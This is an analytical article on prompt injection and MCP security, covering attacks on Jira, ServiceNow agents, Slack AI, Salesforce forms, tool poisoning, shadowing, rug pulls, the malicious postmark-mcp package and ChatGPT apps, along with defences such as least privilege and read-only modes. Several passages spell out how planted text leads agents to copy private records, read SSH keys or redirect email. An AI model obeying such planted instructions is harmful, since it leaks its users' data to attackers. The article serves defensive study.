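Atlassian released its MCP server in May 2025. A month later, researchers at the network security company Cato Networks attacked it through Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help-desk product. *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) describes an outsider who submits a ticket containing instructions through a company's support portal. When a support engineer processes the ticket with an AI model connected to Atlassian's server, the model follows the instructions, collects internal data and writes it into the ticket. The model's queries run with the engineer's permissions, and the outsider never contacts the MCP server. The researchers found many such portals with an ordinary web search.

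Willison (2025), in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, compared the attack with Atlassian's promise that its server keeps data secure and within permissions. The attack did stay within permissions, but it did so by using the engineer's access.

In a note to customers, Atlassian calls the use of MCP clients "a customer-elected action" and lists prompt injection among the risks. It recommends giving the AI as little access as possible, logging what it does, and having a person approve any action that changes data. It doesn't announce any change to the server. Approval would come before the data gets out, since the leak ends with a write to a ticket. However, a support engineer who approves replies all day would have to check each one for text that doesn't belong there.

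Waizel and colleagues suggest blocking tool calls that create, add or edit anything, or raising an alert when one occurs. (Cato sells a product that does this.) Blocking these calls would stop data from leaking this way, but it would also stop the assistant from answering customers. Write access to shared records can also do more damage than a leak. In a hypothetical attack the researchers describe, a ticket from a partner's hijacked account makes the assistant comment on every open issue with a link to a page that installs malware.

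Jira tickets can also contain instructions for coding agents. Snyk (2025) reports that Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs used a malicious support ticket against Cursor in August 2025.

### One ServiceNow ticket copied into another

The clearest example of a shared record comes from ServiceNow, which makes software that companies use to handle requests such as IT problems. Its Now Assist product includes AI agents that can find one another and divide up a task. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni set up two of the ready-made agents, one that summarizes and categorizes tickets and one that reads, creates and updates records. He also created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's.

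Costello planted instructions in this user's ticket to copy another ticket's description into it, using other agents if necessary. When an administrator had the first agent process the ticket, the second agent copied the description. The user could then read, in his own ticket, text that ServiceNow's access rules had blocked him from seeing. Costello had to specify which ticket to copy, but the two tickets in his test had consecutive numbers, so an attacker could easily guess others.

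ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The agents had the administrator's rights because, by default, they run with the privileges of whoever starts the interaction, regardless of who wrote the text they read. In further tests, Costello got an agent to make a malicious user an administrator and, where outgoing mail was available, to email data out.

ServiceNow told Costello that its agents were behaving as intended. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025) quotes him agreeing that this "isn't a bug in the AI", which is why it alarmed him. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that ServiceNow updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but left the feature on by default. Costello would prefer companies to have to switch it on.

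AppOmni recommends that companies that keep the feature use supervised mode, in which a person reviews each action, for any tool that changes records or sends mail. It also recommends putting agents with different jobs in separate teams so that they can't recruit each other. Separate teams would have stopped the demonstrated attack, because the first agent couldn't update tickets by itself. They wouldn't have helped if the administrator had asked the second agent to read the ticket, since that agent can both read and write.

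### A public Slack message and a private channel

An older attack, on Slack AI, also relies on planted instructions but leaks the data through a link. Slack AI answers questions by searching messages in a company's Slack workspace, including those in public channels the user hasn't joined. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, published in August 2024, describes a developer who keeps an API key in a private channel. The attacker, who belongs to the same workspace, creates a public channel with no other members and posts instructions there. When the developer asks Slack AI for the key, the search finds both messages. Slack AI then displays an error message with a link to log in again, and the link's address contains the key. If the developer clicks the link, the attacker's server receives the key.

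Every member of the workspace could write to a public channel, and Slack AI searched with the developer's permissions. The data left through a link to an outside server, and only after someone clicked it, rather than through a Slack message the attacker could read. A filter on links in Slack AI's answers could have stopped this leak, but it would not have stopped the leaks through tickets.

The developer had little chance of tracing the attack, because Slack AI cited only the private message as its source and the attacker's message was not on the first page of search results. In a second test, where the link led to a phishing page, Slack AI did cite the attacker's message.

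Slack first called the evidence insufficient and replied that all members can search public channels, which is "intended behavior". This is true, but the complaint was about a key from a private channel. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* reports that Slack announced a patch one day after PromptArmor published, and Dark Reading's *Slack Patches AI Bug That Let Attackers Steal Data From Private Channels* also reports the patch.

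Attackers had to be members of the workspace, so only insiders and people with a stolen account could carry out the attack. But on 14 August 2024, Slack AI also began to read uploaded files. PromptArmor had finished its tests before this change, but thought it highly likely that a poisoned PDF uploaded by an unsuspecting employee would have the same effect.

### Forms that outsiders can fill in but not read

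Software for customer records often takes in text from public web forms, which the ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce exploited. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) records two more attacks of this kind that Capsule Security found that year, one on Salesforce's Agentforce and one on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents. Salesforce and Microsoft have both issued patches. In the Salesforce attack, called PipeLeak, an employee asks the agent to review a new lead, and the agent retrieves customer data and emails it to the attacker, according to longform.social.

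In September, Zenity published more flaws in Agentforce under the name SalesBleed. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that the attacker's instructions came in through a public lead form and the data left through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up a host's numeric address. A lookup can reach a server that the domain's owner controls, so an attacker who owns the domain can read data that an agent has put into the host name, even if a firewall then blocks the connection. Zenity reported the flaws in June, and Salesforce fixed them in August.

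The attackers in these Salesforce cases needed email or DNS to get data out because someone who fills in a lead form usually can't see the record it creates. But a help desk normally shows customers their own tickets. If a company let potential customers follow their inquiries online, an attacker could read leaked data in the lead record too.

### Read-only modes

If Supabase's server had been in read-only mode, the agent could have read the keys but not inserted them into the ticket. In this mode, Supabase runs each query as a database user without write permission, so the database rejects any write regardless of the injected text. The mode also turns off eleven other tools that make changes. Supabase recommends read-only mode, and its dashboard includes the setting in the server address it generates, but the plain address connects to a server that can write.

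A separate setting limits the server to one project instead of every project in the organization. This wouldn't have helped here, because the tickets and the keys were in the same database.

A read-only mode works only if the database itself enforces it. AppSec Adventures' *A Simple PSQL MCP Server’s SQL Injection* (2025) describes an MCP server for PostgreSQL that ran each query inside a read-only transaction, a group of commands during which the database rejects changes. PostgreSQL accepts several commands in one request, so a caller could end the transaction and then make changes. Connecting as a database user without write permission avoids this weakness.

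A working read-only mode stops an assistant from leaking data by writing it to the database, but another tool in the same session may still be able to send the data out, as the comment tool did in GitLost. Willison saw enormous risk even in a read-only connection and urged Supabase to warn users about it more clearly. The restriction also means that a help desk assistant could summarize tickets but not answer them.

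### Separating customers from one another

Row-level security and similar access rules keep customers out of each other's records. These rules worked in the ServiceNow test, since the low-privileged user couldn't open the other ticket directly. The leak happened because the agent acted with an administrator's rights.

A commenter on Hacker News proposed limiting an agent's permissions based on what it has read. Once the agent had read text from a user, it could do only what both it and that user were allowed to do. After reading a customer's ticket, for example, it could query only data that the customer was allowed to see, so it couldn't leak anyone else's data by copying it into the ticket. This would stop the Supabase, Atlassian and ServiceNow attacks even if nobody recognized the injected text.

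The drawback is that the agent can quickly lose most of its access rights. A request for the latest tickets brings in text from many customers, and the agent could then access only what all of them may see, which could be almost nothing. The company could have the agent handle each ticket in a separate session, but a good answer often depends on internal notes or another customer's earlier case. The commenter himself expected the rule to be "hell to get right" in practice.

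### Warnings wrapped around returned data

Supabase's server also wraps every query result in a warning that discourages the model from following instructions in the data. According to the company's engineer on Hacker News, the published attacks then stopped working, even on less capable models such as Claude Haiku 3.5, which Supabase tested because it considered them easier to fool. He still called the warnings only a mitigation. In September 2025 Supabase listed them, along with its experiments with classifiers that look for dangerous content, among the things it had got wrong, because they "reduced risk but did not eliminate it".

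The warnings are worth having because they add almost no overhead and don't remove any functionality. But Supabase's tests showed only that known attacks failed, and an attacker can keep rewording a ticket until one version works.

Another commenter on Hacker News compared the warnings to cleaning up a stranger's code before running it, which he said had never worked. He would use one context to read the tickets and another to query the database, with ordinary code between them to check what passes through. Cursor has only one context, so he called connecting it to a production database "insane".

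## Tokens and permissions broader than the task

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, destroyed a company's billing records at the request of a user who had no right to change them. "Confused deputy" is now the usual name for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. An assistant that holds a user's token and reads a stranger's text can become one.

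### A compiler with two sources of authority

Hardy calls the story "nearly true". It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler stored in a system directory and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept a statistics file in that directory on which language features people used, so Tymshare's staff had given it a license to write to any file there.

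The billing file was in the same directory. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing file because the compiler's license allowed it.

Hardy finds a problem with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could not refuse to write to other people's directories, because users sometimes had good reasons to ask for that. Checking for the billing file by name would not have protected the other sensitive files in the directory. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and became wrong only when someone added the license. Tymshare then gave programs a way to state which of two authorities they were using, but some applications needed more than two.

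Hardy concluded that a request should include the authority needed to fulfill it. In the system he favored, programs refer to files through capabilities, which identify a file and authorize the holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of its name. Someone with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give, so the compiler would not have to check permissions.

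### The assistant as deputy

In the GitHub demonstration, the owner's token corresponds to the compiler's license and the stranger's issue to the file name. GitHub's access rules worked, since they would have refused the stranger but accepted the owner's token. An assistant that summarizes public issues is harmless until it gets a token for private repositories, much as the compiler was before it got its license.

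The problem is harder to solve for an assistant than for Hardy's compiler. The compiler had separate code for the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer could specify whose authority each piece used. A language model uses the same code for the owner's requests and the stranger's. The host could prompt the model to identify whose request a tool call serves, but the injected text can influence the answer.

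Capabilities could still help if the host grants them before the model reads anything from outside. When the owner asks about the issues in the Pac-Man repository, the host would give the model access only to that repository. If the stranger's issue named the private repositories, the model would still have no access to them. After the Supabase attack, a Hacker News commenter proposed a rule with a similar aim, which limits an agent to what the writer of the text it reads may do. Under that rule, the agent starts with rights that a capability system would never grant and loses them as text arrives.

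MCP deployments also have more parties than Tymshare's computer did. A typical deployment may involve a user, a host and several clients and servers, possibly belonging to different organizations (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*).

### A flaw in proxy servers with the same name

Developers who look up "confused deputy" in MCP's documentation will find a narrower problem. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses the term for an attack on proxy servers, which connect many MCP clients to another company's service. That service knows the proxy under a single client ID, whichever client is asking. The attack works like this:

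1. The user connects to the service through the proxy and approves the access. The service leaves a cookie in the user's browser to record that he has approved this client ID.
2. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives an address of his own as the place to send the result.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts an authorization for the new client.
4. The user clicks it. The service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
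5. The proxy sends an authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for an access token and can now use the service as the victim.

This doesn't involve a language model or text planted for one to read. The problem can also be fixed completely, unlike that of a misled assistant. The proxy must ask for the user's consent separately for each client, show where the tokens will go, and accept only the exact return address that the client registered. It can do this because each client has an ID. The sentences in a model's context have no comparable ID that the model must respect, so following these rules doesn't make a server any less exposed to a poisoned issue.

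The July 2026 revision of MCP deprecated the automatic client registration used in step 2. Proxies that still support it remain open to the attack.

### Token passthrough

An MCP server for a mailbox needs a credential that the mail provider accepts. One shortcut is to forward whatever token the client sends without checking whom it was issued for. The MCP specification forbids this practice, known as token passthrough.

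Model Context Protocol gives several reasons why an MCP server should not pass a client's token on to another provider. The provider's logs may attribute the requests to the wrong program, which makes an incident hard to investigate. Limits and checks that depend on who is calling may stop working. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use it at the others. Someone with a stolen token can also use the MCP server as a proxy for taking data out.

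The rules instead require two tokens. The client holds one that is valid only at the MCP server, and the server obtains another from the provider for its own requests. The Model Context Protocol has required this since June 2025. It also describes passthrough as a possible cause of a confused deputy, since the provider may wrongly assume that someone has already validated the token. This is the third way the field uses "confused deputy", so it helps to check which meaning an author intends.

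Banning passthrough protects tokens from theft and misuse at the wrong service, but it does very little against injected instructions. In the GitHub demonstration, a second token between the server and GitHub would have been as valid as the first, and the requests would still have come from the owner's assistant.

### What different credentials permit

OAuth is the standard that lets a user give one program access to an account on another service without sharing a password. An OAuth access token has scopes, which are labels that specify the resources and actions it permits. The specification's examples include `files:read` and `files:write`. Each service defines its own scopes, so its developers decide how narrow or broad they are.

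GitHub's older "classic" personal access tokens have a scope called `repo`, which gives read and write access to every repository the user can access, public or private. A narrower scope, `public_repo`, covers only public ones. A classic token can't limit access to a single private repository or give read-only access to private code. The newer fine-grained tokens let the user select individual repositories and set access separately for code, issues, pull requests and so on. A classic token limited to `public_repo` would have been enough to stop the 2025 demonstration. But an owner who also wants help with private code needs a broader token, and may well leave it in place afterwards.

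A static API key typically works until someone revokes it. Many services attach no scopes to the key, so whoever holds it can do whatever its account can do.

Administrator-level database keys are the broadest of these credentials. The `service_role` account in the Supabase attack was exempt from the rules that keep customers out of each other's rows. Such a key makes sense in a company's own back-end software, where a programmer has chosen the queries in advance and the software checks the customer's identity before running them. When a model writes the queries, nobody has made those decisions in advance, but the key still gives the same access. This reverses the case Hardy described, in which a change of authority made correct code wrong, because here the code changed while the authority stayed the same.

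### The authorization rules from 2024 to July 2026

Model Context Protocol (2024) initially excluded authentication and authorization from the core specification and left clients and servers to negotiate their own methods.

The March 2025 revision added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1, according to Model Context Protocol. The June revision moved the jobs of signing users in and issuing tokens from MCP servers to a separate authorization server, as Aaron Parecki (2025) explained in a summary of the changes. MCP servers then only had to check the tokens they received.

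The June revision also required clients to say which MCP server a token is for, and servers to reject any token issued for a different one. Model Context Protocol says this is meant to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. The rule is sensible for an assistant with dozens of connections, because a single malicious server could otherwise collect tokens that work elsewhere. However, Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that the rule binds a token to its server only if the authorization server supports this feature.

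According to Model Context Protocol's list of changes, the November 2025 revision added incremental consent, which lets a client start with few scopes and ask for more when it needs them. In January, Stack Overflow (2026) still described the June 2025 version as the more widely implemented one.

The announcement of the July 2026 release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists six proposals on authorization. The most important one addresses mix-up attacks, in which an attacker who runs one authorization server gets the client to send it a code issued by another. Clients must now compare the issuer named in a response with the one they recorded at the start. However, the proposal only encourages honest authorization servers to name themselves, and the check gives no protection when they don't. Another proposal forbids clients from reusing their registered credentials with a different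 authorization server. The remaining four cover registering desktop programs, renewing tokens, how scopes add up, and a detail of how clients find an authorization server.

These rules help the right client get the right token for the right server. An injected instruction takes effect after that, when the client already has a valid token.

Many servers are also not covered by the authorization rules. Authorization is still optional in the current Model Context Protocol specification. Local servers that communicate over standard input and output should not follow the OAuth rules, and should instead take their credentials from the environment, the settings that the computer passes to a program when it starts. A developer who puts a GitHub token or a database key in a configuration file is using MCP as intended, and the protocol does not limit what that credential can access.

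### Permissions that accumulate

For remote servers, the current rules encourage narrow permissions. A server can answer a client's first request with a list of the scopes the operation needs, and the client should ask the user for those. If the client later tries something its token doesn't cover, the server should reject the request and list the missing scopes. The client can then send the user back to the consent screen, a procedure called step-up authorization.

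The Model Context Protocol's guidance warns against requesting every scope at the start. In its example, an attacker steals a token with full access to files, a database and administrative functions, because the server advertised all its scopes and the client requested them all. Yet if a server doesn't specify which scopes an operation needs, the protocol tells the client to request every scope the server advertises. The guidance gives two reasons for this fallback: a general-purpose client can't judge which scopes matter, and the user can decide on the consent screen. The server's developers are supposed to keep the advertised list short. If they don't, the client requests the kind of broad token that the guidance warns about, and only the user can stop it from being granted.

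Permissions also tend to grow. In a step-up, the client should request the new scopes along with all those it requested before, so that the user doesn't lose access needed for other work. An assistant that needed to read files in the morning and write files at noon may then have a token for the file service that allows both. The rules describe how to add scopes but not how to give them up when a task is over.

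Step-up authorization gives some unexpected protection against injection, because a planted instruction that needs a new scope triggers a consent screen. The screen can show the scopes, but not that a sentence in a stranger's issue led to the request. A user who has just asked for several bugs to be fixed may find a request for write access natural. If he agrees, the next injected instruction can use that permission too.

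Short-lived access tokens don't help much when permissions are broader than the task. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends them because a stolen token soon becomes useless. But an injected instruction takes effect during the user's own session, while the token is valid, and many clients can renew an expired token without asking the user.

### One public and twelve private repositories

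Suppose a developer has one public repository, a game, and twelve private ones. A stranger has opened an issue on the game containing an instruction for any assistant to copy private material into a public comment. If the model obeys, GitHub is the only connected service, and no approval prompt stops it, how much can the instruction leak?

The number of private repositories that the injected instruction can expose depends on the token and the job, as the table shows. In the first job, the developer wants a summary of the game's open issues. In the second, a player has reported a crash caused by a private library that the game uses, and the developer wants the assistant to repair the library and reply to the player.

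| Token | Summarize the issues | Repair the library and answer the player |
|---|---|---|
| Account-wide | 12 | 12 |
| Limited to the repositories involved | 0 | 1 |
| Issued for this one task | 0 | 1 |

With the account-wide token, the exposure is the same for both jobs, even though the summary requires no private data at all.

A token limited to the game's repository keeps the other twelve from being exposed during the summary, as long as it is the only token the developer connects. If he creates a token for each of the thirteen repositories and makes them all available in the same session, the model can use each in turn, and the other twelve are exposed again.

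The token issued for one task looks no better in the table, but it is narrower in ways the count leaves out. For the summary, it would only permit reading the game's issues, so the assistant could not leak private data already in its context by posting a comment. A token for everyday work on the game would normally allow writing too. The task token would also expire when the summary was finished, so later injected instructions could not make use of it.

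Someone has to decide what such a token covers before the model reads the stranger's issue. That is easy when the developer asks for a summary of one repository's issues. In the other job, nobody knows that the library is at fault until the assistant has read the player's report, so the request for access to the library has to come after untrusted text has entered the context. The developer can approve that request himself if he knows his code well enough to see that it makes sense.

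The numbers also understate the damage when a repository contains credentials for other systems.

### Whether least privilege is enough

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. Applying it is arguably the first fix to make, because its protection doesn't depend on how the model reacts to a prompt injection. Invariant Labs recommended it but said that token permissions are often too rigid and limit what an agent can do. That rigidity is a minor drawback for a developer who works on one repository at a time.

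The principle can't prevent every leak, because a scope specifies only a resource and an action, such as reading the library or commenting on the game. It can't express a rule that text from the library must stay out of the comments. If a token allows reading from a set of places R and writing to a set of places W, the assistant can copy text from any place in R to any place in W, which gives |R| × |W| possible flows.

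The account-wide token allows 13 × 13 = 169 flows. The developer mostly wants the 13 that begin and end in the same repository. Of the other 156, 12 run from a private repository to the public game, like the leak in the demonstration. Another 132 run from one private repository to another, which are also leaks if, say, a contractor has access to one of them. The last 12 run from the public game to a private repository and reveal nothing, although they could bring in malicious code.

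For the library repair, the narrowest useful token still permits four flows between two repositories. Three are harmless to privacy, but the fourth, from the library to the game's public comments, is the leak. The developer can remove it only by revoking permission to read the library or to answer the player. Blocking this flow completely would be too strict, because even an honest answer such as "the crash came from a rounding error and is now fixed" contains information from the private library. The developer wants a little of that information to get through and the rest to stay private, and no list of scopes can express that.

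Two earlier cases show the same limit. In both, permissions that each looked modest allowed a leak when combined. In GitLost, the right to read repositories and post one comment was enough. ShadowLeak needed only the right to read a mailbox, because the data left through a browsing tool that no mail permission governs.

The Model Context Protocol documentation claims only that properly minimizing permissions "constrains compromise impact". That is right, because narrower permissions make leaks smaller and prevent some of them.

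Limiting permissions to the task helps least for an assistant that answers email. The assistant has to read messages from strangers, look up older private messages and send replies. A permission to read mail typically covers the whole mailbox, whoever wrote the messages. The minimum permissions for this task therefore include everything an attacker needs. The token can't enforce Meta's option of having a person check each draft, because Gmail's scope for creating drafts also permits sending them. The assistant's host or the MCP mail server's code has to enforce that check.

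## Instructions hidden in tools and servers

A check in a mail server's code protects the user only if the server's developer is honest. In the leaks described so far, the developers were honest and the attacker's text arrived in a tool's result, such as an email or a support ticket. A dishonest developer can also hide instructions in a tool's description, which the host places in the model's context before the user has asked anything, or write server code that steals data whenever the tool runs. The malicious code works even if the model does everything right.

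### Tool poisoning

*MCP Security Notification* (Invariant Labs, 1 April 2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for hiding instructions in a tool's description. The company built a tool that adds two numbers and connected it to the code editor Cursor. The tool also took a note as a third argument. In the description, the company instructed the model to read two files on the user's computer and pass their contents as the note. The files were Cursor's MCP configuration file, which often contains credentials for other servers, and the user's private SSH key, which can give access to other computers.

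When the user asked for a sum, Cursor read both files and sent them. It asked for approval first, but even the expanded dialog didn't show the full arguments, so the user couldn't see the key. Willison completed the example with code that posts the note to an outside server before returning the sum, so the user still gets the right answer.

Whatever the model writes in a tool's arguments goes to the server, so a single poisoned tool can both give the model the attacker's instructions and send data back to the attacker. The attacker then needs only some private data that the assistant can access, and the conversation itself may be enough. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) gives an example of a tool description that instructs the model to forward the whole conversation when the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". An attacker could also have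 the model forward the conversation when something like an API key appears in it, which would reduce the amount of worthless text collected.

Invariant Labs criticizes MCP's security model for assuming that tool descriptions are trustworthy. Some trust is hard to avoid, because descriptions are meant to influence the model. An honest developer might use one to tell the model to look up a customer's number before calling the tool. A host can train its model to distrust instructions in an email, but a model that ignored tool descriptions couldn't use the tools properly. Many applications show users only a simplified version of the descriptions, so users may approve a server without seeing the full text.

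### Interference with another server's tools

A poisoned description can also change how the model uses a different server's tools, which Invariant Labs calls shadowing. In its test, Cursor was connected to a trusted server that sent email and a malicious one that added numbers. The researchers used the adding tool's description to tell the model that all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. Cursor sent the user's email to that address, even though the user had named a different recipient.

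MCP's separation between servers didn't prevent this. The host had put both servers' descriptions in the same context, so the malicious server didn't need access to the other server's data.

A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined shadowing with a description that changes after the user has approved it, which the company calls a "rug pull". The attack took four steps:

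1. The user connects an assistant to a WhatsApp server and to the attacker's server, which offers a random fact of the day. The second server's description is harmless, and the user approves it.
2. The next time the attacker's server starts, it supplies a new description with instructions about WhatsApp's sending tool. The assistant's application doesn't notify the user of the change.
3. The assistant lists the user's WhatsApp chats, which puts the messages in its context.
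4. When the user has it send a message, the model changes the recipient to the attacker's number and adds the chat history.

The legitimate WhatsApp server provided both the private data and the means of sending it out. The attacker's server supplied only a tool description, and the model never called the tool, so running that server in a sandbox would not have prevented the leak. WhatsApp's encryption didn't prevent it either, because the assistant had the same access to the messages as the user.

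Cursor asked for approval before sending the message. The dialog showed a phone number, which many users wouldn't recognize as wrong, and a message that appeared to be just "Hi". The stolen text was far to the right on the same line, and Cursor hid the scroll bar, but a careful user could have found the text by scrolling.

Two days later, Invariant Labs added an experiment without a malicious server. The attacker sent the victim an ordinary WhatsApp message containing instructions, which reached the model in the output of the tool that lists chats. The wording from the first experiment failed. Cursor leaked the user's recent contacts only after the researchers made their text look like the end of one message record and the start of something else. They found this slightly harder than putting instructions in a tool description. They suggested two possible reasons: developers train models to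 give tool results less authority, and the results are less prominent in the context. They reported no success rates for either experiment, so the size of the difference is unknown.

### Checking for changes after approval

Invariant Labs recommends that the host keep a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) of each description the user approves. If the description changes, the hash no longer matches and the host can ask for approval again. This would have exposed the change in step 2 of the WhatsApp attack. But honest developers revise their descriptions too, and a user who has already approved several harmless changes may not read the next one.

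A hash also can't show that a description was malicious from the start, or that the server's code has changed while its description stayed the same. Users can keep a local server at a fixed version, but the owner of a remote server can replace its code at any time.

The July 2026 revision of MCP makes comparisons a little easier. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal behind one of its main changes, bars a server's list of tools from depending on the connection or on earlier calls. The list may still change over time or differ between users with different permissions, so a server could show a poisoned description to one chosen customer without breaking this rule. A malicious developer also has little reason to follow the rules.

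### postmark-mcp

Postmark, which sends email for other companies' software, publishes an MCP server on GitHub. In September 2025 a developer calling himself phanpak put a copy of it on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, as postmark-mcp. The security company Koi found that one added line of code in version 1.0.16 sent the developer a blind copy of every outgoing email. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, gives the same version and method. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its server on npm.

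The model called the mail tool with the correct recipient and text, and the server added the extra recipient afterwards. An approval prompt would therefore have shown a correct email, and an injection filter would have had nothing to detect. Narrower permissions wouldn't have helped, because the server's code needed only permission to send mail.

The theft met two of the three conditions, since private data passed through the server and the blind copy sent it to the attacker. But it did not require untrusted text in the context, so postmark-mcp was ordinary malicious software packaged as an MCP server. Users had mistakenly trusted the package's publisher, rather than let an assistant act on a stranger's email. They could have avoided the malicious package by following the link to the server from Postmark's own site.

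Koi called the Postmark-MCP package the first malicious MCP server found in real use. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version two days later. This short interval makes Koi's account of how the developer gained users' trust less convincing. Koi emphasizes that the first fifteen versions worked perfectly and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious.

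Koi also estimated that the developer received 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It started with 1,500 weekly downloads and assumed that 20% were in active use, that each of those was a separate organization, and that each organization sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi admits that this is guesswork. Paubox, which sells secure email, reports a total of 1,643 downloads before the package's removal, and a download doesn't mean that anyone used the server to send mail.

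The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer deleted the package from npm. The deletion prevented new downloads but left existing installations in place, so Koi told users to uninstall the server and replace any credentials they had sent by email.

### Confused ChatGPT

ChatGPT apps, which OpenAI introduced in October 2025, are MCP servers that can also display an interactive panel in the conversation. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) counted 888 in OpenAI's catalogue on 4 May 2026, up from 122 in December. OpenAI had made 32, and the other 856 were third-party connectors. Apps that a user invokes in the same chat share its context.

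OpenAI lets each app's panel post a follow-up message to the model. A recipe app, for example, can use this to ask which ingredients could be substituted. The message stays in the context for the rest of the chat, without a reliable label showing which app wrote it. Wang and colleagues also found two settings for these messages that OpenAI had not documented. One gives a message the same priority as the platform's own instructions, and the other hides the message from the user. They found no third-party app that used either setting.

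They tested the attack with two apps they had written. The user asks a sightseeing app for viewpoints near Tokyo. The app returns a genuine list but also posts a false message that the user needs to go to Osaka. When the user later asks for hotels, ChatGPT has the hotel app search in Osaka. In a second version, the planted message makes ChatGPT call the hotel app immediately, although the user hasn't asked for a hotel.

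Both versions worked on all six models tested, from o3 to GPT-5.5 Thinking, and neither needed the undocumented settings. One model required different wording. The researchers ran several chats per model but did not report how often the attacks succeeded.

ChatGPT rejected direct calls from the sightseeing app to the hotel app, so the sightseeing app had to get the model to call the hotel app using the model's authority. This makes the model a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. The user trusted each app to do its own job but had not agreed to let one control another.

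Measured against the three conditions, the tests showed that a malicious app can get text into the context and that the text can affect another app, but they didn't show a leak. Wang and colleagues leave data theft for future work but expect that an app could make the model email out results from other apps. That seems plausible, since the second version made the model call a tool with arguments the attacker chose. A malicious app could also offer its own tool to receive the data. But a model that accepts a change of city may still refuse to send out private data, as Radware found in its early attempts at ShadowLeak. The figure of 856 connectors counts the third-party apps in the catalogue, not apps that the researchers found to be malicious or vulnerable.

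The study compared several other ways to get instructions into the context of GPT-5.5 Thinking. Instructions in a tool's description influenced the model, but it resisted every version placed in the structured data of a tool's result, even though it received them. Invariant Labs had also found descriptions more effective than results in its WhatsApp experiments, although neither team measured the difference.

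OpenAI reviews apps before listing them, but the researchers never submitted theirs. They argue that a review could easily miss the attack because an app can fetch the text of its messages from its developer's server after approval. This is much like a rug pull, except that the changed text is in a message instead of a tool description.

Wang and colleagues reported the problem to OpenAI on 9 March 2026. OpenAI ruled it out of scope for its bounty program, which treated prompt injection as model behavior, not a platform vulnerability. As of May, third-party apps could still use both undocumented settings. OpenAI has a good reason to keep follow-up messages, though only 75 of the 888 apps used them, fewer than the paper implies when it refers to breaking "a substantial fraction" of apps. It has much less reason to keep the two settings open to third parties, because removing them would not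 affect any documented feature.

A more thorough fix would give each app a separate context and pass only selected results between them. That would make it harder to combine apps, for example to add a flight from one app to a calendar in another. The model would still have to read each result to decide whether to pass it on, so malicious text in the result could influence that decision.

### Whether the July 2026 revision exposes credentials

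In September 2026, Kale argued in VentureBeat that MCP's July revision lets attackers turn planted text into stolen credentials. His main concern is handles, the strings that replaced sessions and appear in the conversation. He draws partly on Pik's *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready* (2026), which appeared two months before the final specification. Pik works for Backslash, a company that sells security software for employees' computers.

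Handles are easier to expose than the old identifier. That identifier traveled in a header the model didn't see, so injected text couldn't make the model reveal it. But to steal a handle, an attacker has to get text into the context and get the handle out, and anyone who can do that can already steal private data from the conversation. A stolen handle makes the leak worse only if it gives access to something beyond the conversation and the server accepts it from the attacker.

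If a server with a login makes the recommended identity check, its handles don't have to be secret. Similarly, an outsider can't read a private GitHub pull request just by knowing its number. For servers without a login, Alexander recommends long random handles that expire. He describes the change as wider exposure, "not a new class of vulnerability".

None of this advice is binding, so a server can accept a handle from the wrong user and still comply with the specification. Kale is therefore right that much depends on each server's developer, but this was also true before July. Pik describes old sessions as bound to a user, yet Alexander notes that the session manager in MCP's Python development kit checked only the session identifier, so any other logged-in user who obtained it could take over the session. *Compatibility at a Cost* (March 2026) also traced silent prompt injection and other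 attacks to optional clauses in the specification that development kits had implemented badly.

The change also affects fewer servers than the warnings suggest. In a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, classified by a language model, 90% did not reference the session identifier and only 2.5% used it to store application state. Some local servers keep state in memory instead, and the proposal encourages them to switch to handles too.

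An attacker could also plant a handle instead of stealing one. In Pik's example, a malicious tool result contains an identifier that the attacker controls. If the assistant saves private data under that identifier, the attacker can read it, much as in the leaks through support tickets. An identity check would prevent this unless the attacker had given the user access to the record.

Pik's second warning concerns Roots, a feature that lets a host tell a server which folders to work in. Roots is only deprecated in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) list of changes and will keep working for at least a year, but Pik writes that it "no longer exists" and that MCP has lost its structural limit on file access. Roots is also a weak limit, because it relies on the server to ask for the list of folders and respect it. A malicious local server could read any other file that the user's account could open.

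Kale and Pik also say that network security tools can't see the new attacks. This is true of local servers, whose traffic doesn't cross the network. But with a remote server, the handle is an argument in a web request, which a company's gateway can inspect if it can decrypt the traffic. The revision also requires the tool's name in a header so that gateways can recognize calls more easily.

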